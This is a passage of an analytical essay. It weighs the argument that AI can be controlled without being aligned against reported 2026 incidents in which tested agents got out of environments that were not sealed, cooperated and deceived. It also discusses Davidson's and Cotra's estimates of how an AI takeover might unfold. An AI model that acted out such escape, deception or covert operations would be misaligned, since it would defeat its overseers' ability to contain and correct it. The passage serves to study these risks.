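In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI systems without aligning them. They say this needs no scientific breakthrough and doesn't even seem especially hard. If they are right, a misaligned system might be unable to escape the usual delays even if it tried.

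They keep this argument separate from their forecast of slow economic change. Someone could accept that hospitals and law firms will take decades to adopt AI and still doubt that people can control a misaligned system. Evidence of slow adoption therefore doesn't settle the argument about safety.

The agents in the Hugging Face and AISI incidents of 2026 were being tested, and one of the OpenAI models was never meant for release. This is a problem for their claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, and that this leaves time to respond. AISI concludes that harm can come from capable agents during internal research, as well as from people who misuse public products.

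Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting an agent to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that ordinary precautions would have prevented much of the trouble. Some experts support this answer, including Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whom Booth interviewed. She points out that OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. On this reading, the developers had neglected control, and the incidents don't show that control is impossible.

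An OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody can patch every way out a creative AI might find. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, wants stronger containment but also thinks people should prepare for a time when even the best practices aren't enough. A physically isolated system, which can't reach the internet, customers or a company's records, is safer partly because it can do less useful work, so companies will face competitive pressure to connect it.

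The other part of their reply is that AI can't overcome limits outside itself by improving its own design. This is right about how long an experiment takes, but less convincing about limits that people maintain. An improved system would face the same officials and security software, but it might be better at getting past both.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. People still direct AI research, but the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in October 2026 makes self-improvement seem less distant.

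### Takeover before three trillion dollars

In 2023 Davidson estimated a chance of about 15 per cent that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive before AI was adding 3 trillion dollars a year to the world economy, not counting the value of AI's work on AI research. He called the estimate especially uncertain.

The number was low because adding 3 trillion dollars corresponds to automating only about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks. Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60 per cent of those tasks, and probably more than 85 per cent, before it could take over. Companies would also be working hard to make money from AI and, he hoped, to stop it from seizing power.

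He didn't go lower because adoption might lag behind a fast takeoff, and developers might keep their best systems for research.

AI has not reached the economic threshold. If everyone in the world saved 2.1 per cent of their working hours, as Americans report, and turned all of that time into extra output, the gain would be about 1 trillion dollars a year on Davidson's figures. The true gain from saved time is probably smaller, because AI use is much lower in many countries. The share of hours that Americans report saving grew by about 20 per cent a year between late 2024 and mid-2026. At that rate, it would reach 6 per cent around the end of 2031. Work that people delegate entirely to agents, which surveys barely count, would bring that date forward.

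Cotra wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is an impression of how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived, and there is no scale to check it against. The second half might also be far harder than the first. Cotra forecast more specifically that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. That would be the first step on Cotra's route to a takeover, and most of the route would remain.

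Davidson's estimate now looks somewhat low. Adoption has been slow and progress in AI research fast, which makes the order he thought unlikely easier to imagine. But the best agent can now complete two in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so AI could add a lot of value if firms started using it for such work.

The answer also depends on how a takeover would happen. If a system first had to become indispensable to companies, governments and armies, people would have to hand it an enormous amount of work, and by then AI would almost certainly be adding more than 3 trillion dollars a year. A takeover could happen earlier only if it required much less adoption, for example if the system gained control of one AI company and then seized power directly.
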